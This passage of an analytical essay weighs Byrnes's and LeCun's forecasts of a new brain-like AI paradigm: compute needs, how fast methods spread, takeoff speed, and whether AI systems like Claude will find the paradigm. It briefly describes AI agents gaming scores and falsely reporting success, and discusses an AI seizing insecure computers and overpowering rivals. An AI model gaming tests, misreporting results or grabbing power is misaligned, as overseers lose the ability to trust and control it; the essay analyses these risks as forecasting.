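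The overhang also depends on whether the method suits existing chips. Byrnes says GPUs wouldn't be ideal for a very different kind of AI but should work well enough, since chips originally designed for graphics already run many other kinds of program. He expects researchers to do most of the necessary software work before anyone pays much attention to the new method.

Suppose the new method gets only 1% of a GPU's top speed, perhaps because it uses scattered connections. A data centre with 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1,000 at full speed, or 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is still enough for 10,000 minds if each needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, as Byrnes estimates, but for only ten if each needs 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's main range. To run more than ten, a company would have to wait for better software or for new chips, which take years to design and manufacture.

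Byrnes says that if he is badly wrong about computing needs, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss an important principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate by using more computing power. Greenblatt similarly objects that the first version could be 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. Whether that would slow the transition depends on how many GPUs a version as efficient as the brain would need. If it would need one, the first version would need 1,000, which is a modest cluster. If it would need 10,000, the first version would need 10 million, which is more than anyone has in one place.

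### How fast a breakthrough spreads

LeCun expects no group to get far ahead, because breakthroughs spread quickly. He told Fridman that other researchers reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, within three months, without especially detailed information. Knowing that something is possible is often reason enough to attempt it, and people take ideas with them when they change jobs. He thinks this movement of people and ideas made Silicon Valley successful.

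Three months seems too short for AlphaGo, at least if we count only programs of similar strength. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, was beating top professionals online towards the end of that year. But eight or nine months is still quick, and nobody kept a monopoly on superhuman Go.

Reasoning models are a better test, because the companies involved had much more to gain. OpenAI hid o1's full chain of reasoning, but DeepSeek published a comparable model and its method four months after o1's release. Others moved much faster once the method was public. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect for under $30, in a small model that learned a number game. In early February, a group led by Stanford researchers trained the reasoning model s1 on 1,000 examples in 26 minutes, using 16 H100s.

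Both of these cheap copies started from language models that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained and released, and s1 was also trained on reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. Nobody could have built a reasoning model from scratch for $30. LeCun was right about how fast the idea would spread, but the companies with the most computing power still had the best models.

Byrnes's paradigm wouldn't need the expensive part. Once people know how it works, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks publication would make takeoff even sharper, because far more people would be working on a problem that was already nearly solved. If 300 people could divide the work perfectly, they would finish his upper estimate of 30 person-years in about five weeks. Real research doesn't divide so neatly, but publication would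 probably still speed up the work.

So LeCun could be right that the method would spread within months, and Byrnes could also be right that this wouldn't make takeoff gradual. The importance of a lead depends on how much AI improves before others catch up. Suppose the leader is four months ahead. If AI's ability doubles once a year, the leader's system is about 26% better than its rivals', which might hardly matter. If it doubles once a month, the leader's system is sixteen times as good, which could decide who controls the technology.

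Reasoning models didn't improve nearly that fast, so they can't show what would happen in Byrnes's scenario. They are slight evidence against his claim about publication, though, because thousands of people began working on the method in early 2025 and progress was rapid but not explosive. He could fairly reply that language models need far more computing power and human data than the brain does, so the extra researchers soon ran into limits that the new paradigm wouldn't have.

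It is harder to judge whether a company could keep a new method secret. LeCun's mechanism works best when a company shows that something is possible, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo and OpenAI did with o1. Safe Superintelligence had no product for rivals to imitate in its first two years, and Ilya Sutskever wouldn't describe his main ideas. Daniel Gross, its co-founder and first chief executive, did leave for Meta in 2025, which is the kind of move LeCun has in mind. No recognisable copy of Sutskever's method followed in public, but it's impossible to tell whether the company kept its secret or didn't yet have one worth copying.

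A laboratory that needs only ten GPUs could keep its work secret for longer than today's large AI companies can. It wouldn't have to impress investors to fund a giant data centre, and its electricity use wouldn't reveal the project. Language models have required thousands of employees and conspicuous buildings, so their history may make secrecy look harder than it would be under Byrnes's paradigm.

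### Fast takeoff and concentrated power

Cheap AI would make takeoff faster and make it easier for many groups to take part. Several hundred groups could train dangerous systems within the same month. If AI is very expensive to build, three companies could spend fifteen years building it, with plenty of warning, and still end up with most of the world's power.

LeCun fears something like the slow, concentrated case. He told Fridman that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was a much bigger danger than everything else, because a few companies could end up controlling what everyone reads and hears. He wants companies to release their models openly, but if running one human-level system takes 100,000 GPUs, as he estimates, publishing the method won't give most people access to it. They would have to rent it from somebody with a data centre until the hardware became much cheaper,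 which may be why he thinks new kinds of chip are necessary.

Byrnes thinks openness would fail for a different reason. He borrows the term "free energy" for unused opportunities for an AI to gain power, such as poorly secured computers and unexploited ways of making money. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI systems could use up these opportunities first, leaving less for a dangerous one. Byrnes imagines mediocre AGI spreading around the world for five years and taking every opportunity it can find. He thinks a much more capable system would still see many that the earlier ones had missed. He argues that adding a few stages between the two wouldn't help, because at least one step would still be big enough for the new system to overpower everything before it.

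This works if there are only three or five steps, but with fifty steps, each system might be only slightly better than the one before, and the defenders could upgrade too. Byrnes says he finds such gradual progress implausible. His argument about concentrated power therefore depends on the sudden takeoff he already expects, so it isn't independent evidence for one.

Governments would also have very different options in the two cases. They can find and inspect a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but gaming cards would be much harder to track. Nvidia had already sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly, it seems, to people with gaming PCs. Even if training is extremely expensive, that may not limit the technology to a few groups for long. Byrnes expects somebody to leak a trained system sooner or later, and anyone with enough hardware could then run it without paying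 for the training. How far it would spread depends on how much hardware a copy needs, since almost anyone could get Byrnes's single gaming card but very few could get LeCun's 100,000 GPUs.

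## Whether people or AI systems find the new paradigm

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and one of them could find the new paradigm before human researchers do. Byrnes and LeCun, however, both picture humans finding it.

If people find the new paradigm soon, with language models as assistants, the new systems could appear in a world much like today's. An AI system able to find the paradigm could probably speed up plenty of other research too, so rapid change would have begun before the paradigm shifted, and the shift would add to it.

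A company that already had 1,000 AI researchers, each as productive as a human researcher, could do Byrnes's 30 person-years of remaining work in eleven days, if the work divided neatly and never had to wait for an experiment. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would fall when optimization power was already very high. The jump might look smaller, though, because the new system would be overtaking much better AI than today's.

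### Byrnes's two replies

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes considers the objection that language models will discover the new paradigm themselves, which would make it one more stage in a continuous process of AI improving AI. He replies first that he doesn't expect this. He thinks language models will probably help, but as another of the useful tools researchers have always had, like Google or PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks.

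His second reply is that he isn't sure he would care. He sees the world before the shift as a lesser problem that most alignment researchers already work on, and he wants to talk about the world after it.

He has a point about the danger, since a brain-like algorithm would be just as hard to control whether people or AI discovered it. But his reply weakens his forecast that superintelligence will arrive before AI causes mass job losses. If AI systems are good enough at research to invent the new paradigm, the economy will probably be changing quickly already, and governments will have had some experience of powerful AI. Anyone who has to defend against the new system will also have better AI to help them.

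So the second reply is enough for someone who only wants to know how dangerous the new paradigm is, but how sudden the transition will be depends a lot on the first reply.

### Was the answer simple?

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to answer a different objection, that somebody would already have found a much better paradigm if one existed. He imagined a critic saying that billions of dollars of company money would have solved the problem by now, or that its proof must be extremely complicated. He answered both with "Maybe! But not necessarily."

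Companies then applied their models to famous mathematics problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a language model first resolved a somewhat famous open problem in May 2026, and that the Riemann proof came exactly six months later. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In an exchange Mowshowitz describes, Claude did no better, giving such an effort a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days.

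At first the proof looked far from elegant. Alpöge released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no explanatory paper. Alpöge had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the real figure was about 60,000 and that Alpöge had lengthened the proof partly for fun.

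Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the shorter version passed every check.

The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis has a short outline that mathematicians can already follow, but nobody has yet found a short version of the difficult part. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the theorem. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out an arithmetic bound it depends on. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen assumptions, without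 proving any of them outright.

That part may be long because it uses so much earlier number theory. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Few people know all of that work, but a language model has probably read most of it.

The missing learning algorithm could be similar. No person can read all the neuroscience papers that Byrnes thinks researchers could draw on. If the important clues are scattered across those papers, a language model has a large advantage.

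It's too early to say whether the proof can be simplified into an elegant one. If it can, Byrnes will have been right that a simple idea can stay hidden for generations. But a language model will have done much of the work of finding it, which weakens his comparison with Google.

### Was Claude a tool?

Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, gives the best account of who did what. Alpöge was already trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he then guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

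Alpöge gives one example that he thought would astonish mathematicians. The argument needed to repeat a construction called a theta lift, which turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another kind. Claude suggested a chain of lifts whose length is the square root of the range of numbers under study, which means about 1,000 lifts in a row for the primes up to a million. Alpöge specializes in number theory, but he admits that he has little mastery of this area.

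Neither a search engine nor PyTorch does that. Byrnes's comparison was reasonable for the models of June 2025, but it doesn't describe what happened here. The proof also counts against his more recent remark, in the interview with Liron, that language models struggle more the further they go beyond what humans have explored. Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

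Still, a person chose the problem, found the simplified setting and decided where to take it next. Alpöge's timeline covers 41 days, from a result OpenAI published on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November, and he had been working with Claude for months.

People steered the AI much less in OpenAI's own October release. Torres cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasted Alpöge's long collaboration with OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt. But people still wrote those prompts, and in mathematics software can help sort good proofs from bad ones. The release contained 377 results, which would take more than 31 years of work to check in a field where each one took a person a month.

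### How much AI research AI can do

OpenAI has measured how well its agents do AI research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

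If OpenAI meets that target, automated researchers will exist before 2030, Byrnes's earliest date for the new paradigm. They would then take part in the search for it on almost any of his timelines, though companies often miss targets like this one.

In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

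The longer tasks are the more interesting ones. If a long task were just two short ones in a row, each with its own 46% chance of success, agents would finish only 21% of them. They finished 35%, which suggests that they notice and repair some of their own mistakes. (The long tasks may also differ from the short ones in other ways, so this is only a rough comparison.)

These figures cover only work that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't mean that AI does nearly half of OpenAI's research alone. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users, and neither job requires inventing a way of learning.

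OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The company also said that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). In its September report, OpenAI warned that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably speed up less than coding and experiments do by its measures.

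Judging which ideas to pursue is often called research taste. Picking the next experiment takes some of it, but deciding that a whole field is working on the wrong kind of algorithm takes much more. LeCun and Byrnes have both made that judgement, though nobody knows yet whether they made it well. Nobody has shown that a language model can make this kind of judgement well.

### When the answer is hard to check

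Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. Williams also takes seriously the opposite possibility, that AI could solve the hardest mathematics problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Many improvements to existing AI are easy to test. An agent can measure in an afternoon whether a change makes a language model cheaper to train without making it worse. Progress toward a new learning method is much harder to test, because nobody can yet describe exactly the algorithm that language models are missing. Alpöge and Claude, by contrast, knew exactly which statement they had to prove.

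Checking the Riemann proof took a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that several independent programs accepted the proof. Somebody has to test a learning method by training a system with it, because no program can certify it in the same way. Results from a small system can be misleading, as the transformer's modest early lead was, so an agent that tried a thousand ideas on tiny models could easily throw away the best one.

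An AI researcher that looked only at scores could also keep a bad model, such as one that scores well because it practiced on the test's own puzzles. LeCun's problem of collapse is a clearer example, because a collapsed network predicts perfectly but has learned nothing, and the AI researcher would still report success.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) bases a broader objection on this kind of failure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks AI becomes good at whatever it can practise. Programming is a lucky case because the internet is full of programs. For most jobs it contains only writing about the job, and learning from that is like learning chess from the commentary without seeing the games. A more efficient learner wouldn't help if the data it needs doesn't exist.

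AI systems doing research in a sealed data centre could invent their own exercises, but Reed doubts they could tell whether success on them reflected real ability. As evidence, he points to the coding test SWE-bench, where the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He concludes that AI research cut off from the world would raise test scores much more than real ability.

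Reed anticipates the reply that the AI researchers don't need to know every job, because they only need to invent a very good continual learner that could pick up the rest once it was out in the world. He answers that they couldn't compare continual-learning algorithms without a wide range of real problems to test them on, which evolution had.

This is a serious objection to a fast takeoff inside a sealed data centre, but it seems too strong as a claim about finding the algorithm. The problems that human brains evolved to solve were real but not very varied. They included finding food and getting along with relatives, yet the same brains can design rockets. So a learning method can work on nearly any problem without being trained on every kind. Unfamiliar games, simulated robots and old scientific data would make a fairly varied set of problems, and researchers could hold some back until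 the end. Reed would reasonably object that these are just more tests, but they would be much harder to game than a single benchmark.

The objection also applies to people. A human team in Byrnes's basement would also have no customers and would have to judge its ideas on toy problems. If toy problems are good enough for the human team, it isn't clear why they wouldn't be good enough for AI agents. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies have plenty of customers whose complaints they can learn from. So the lack of feedback may slow the search, but it gives little reason to expect people to find the new paradigm before AI systems do.

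Byrnes's own estimate of the computing power needed suggests that AI systems are more likely to find the new paradigm. If ten or so H100s are enough for each attempt, a company with 100,000 similar chips could try 10,000 designs at once, far more than its human staff could think of or keep track of. Agents that are good at proposing and comparing experiments would then be very useful, even if most of their ideas were bad. If each attempt took a whole data centre, as LeCun's figures imply, the company could make only one at a time, and human judgement about which to make would matter much more.

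### What would settle it

The clearest evidence would be a paper on a new learning method that credits the main ideas to an AI system. The system would need to have started from a goal as vague as "find a better way to learn from experience". The researchers would also have to publish the record of the work, since it's easy to forget how many hints a model got.

Other people would then need to test the method on problems they chose after the AI had finished, so that neither the AI nor its developers could have tailored the method to them. The method's advantage would also have to hold as the systems got bigger. If the method met both conditions, Byrnes's first reply would be wrong, and the rapid change before the shift would already have started. If a human team published such a method first, using language models only for coding and literature search, Byrnes would have been right that people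 would find the new paradigm.

Researchers could try a cheaper version now by training a strong model only on text from before 2017 and asking it to improve on the translation software of the time. If it came up with something like the transformer, that would be good evidence that AI can make the kind of discovery this argument is about. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model trained on so much less text would probably be weaker at everything else too.
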